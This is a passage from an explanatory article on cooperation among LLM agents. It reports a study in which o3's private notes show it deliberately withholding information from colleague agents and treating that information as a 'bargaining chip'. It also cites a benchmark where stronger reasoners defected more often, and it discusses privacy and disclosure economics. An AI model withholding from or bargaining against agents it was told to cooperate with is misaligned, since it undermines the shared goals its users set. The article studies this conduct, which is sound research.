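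The contrast is clearest for o3, which did almost perfectly when it didn't have to share. Its private notes fit this pattern, with 39.3% containing explicit withholding or talk of leverage. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It shared readily but was bad at asking and submitting.

The explanation is less convincing for o3-mini. The model answered about 95% of requests under normal conditions, and only 0.1% of its notes showed deliberate withholding. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system automated the requests, although this should have made the work easier. The automatic requests may have confused it, in which case the sharing test doesn't measure willingness alone.

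Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. One was telling agents exactly what to do, including to answer requests, which nearly doubled the output of o3 and GPT-5 mini. Another was paying the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of a task's value. This nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, which was still less than half of what the simple program achieved.

The third remedy hid the other agents' revenues, public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes from the agents. Average output rose for seven of the eight models, though only slightly for some, and fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some models may compete less when they can't see who is ahead, while others may use the same information to coordinate. But the researchers hid all three together, so it isn't clear which mattered.

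Capability and performance were almost uncorrelated across the eight models (*r* = 0.16, *p* = 0.71), so the experiment doesn't show that more capable models cooperate less in general. Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship in either direction, and all of them date from 2025, so their ranking is weak evidence about current models. Some newer evidence comes from games where players do gain by defecting. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which stronger reasoners defected more readily when they played only once. The benchmark also tested ways to sustain cooperation, including reputation, mediators and binding contracts.

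The result is still a reason not to assume that agents share a goal just because they were told to. The coding agents in CooperBench mostly failed while trying to help each other, whereas o3 often treated its colleagues as trading partners.

### What privacy is worth

An agent that shares everything would do very well in this experiment, because none of the information was confidential. Real agents often hold confidential information, such as medical records, business plans or the highest price their user will pay. The bonus for sharing also made some agents send more than others had asked for. Gemini 2.5 Pro's truthful messages rose from 108% to 126% of the number of requests. In a company with confidential files, the same bonus could reward an agent for leaking them.

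Disclosing a person's information may lose them money. Suppose an AI agent shops for a buyer who values a product at $40. The seller has no production costs and knows only that customers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. His best price is $50, so the buyer doesn't buy. If her agent proves that she would pay exactly $40, he charges $40 and she gains nothing. If the agent can prove only that she would pay no more than $50, and other customers in that range do the same, the seller's best price for them is $25. She then gains $15 and he gains a sale. In this case, partial disclosure is better for her than silence or full disclosure.

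If healthy people show an insurer their genetic test results, the insurer may assume the worst about everyone who doesn't, which makes it harder to keep results private. Ali and colleagues note that in 2008 the US Congress banned health insurers from basing contracts on such results. In their analysis, voluntary disclosure can leave the insured person better or worse off than if disclosure were impossible, depending on how insurers and customers come to interpret it.

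Hirshleifer's argument about timing also applies here. People can insure each other against an illness only while none of them knows who will get it. If everyone's test results are public before they buy insurance, those at high risk have to cover the cost of the illness themselves, even though nobody has lied or withheld anything.

Drivers also give up some privacy. A car that broadcasts its position several times a second helps other vehicles avoid it, but anyone with enough receivers along the road could work out where its owner lives and works. The car could make this harder by changing its identifier regularly, but other vehicles would then be less able to recognise a car that had sent them false messages before.
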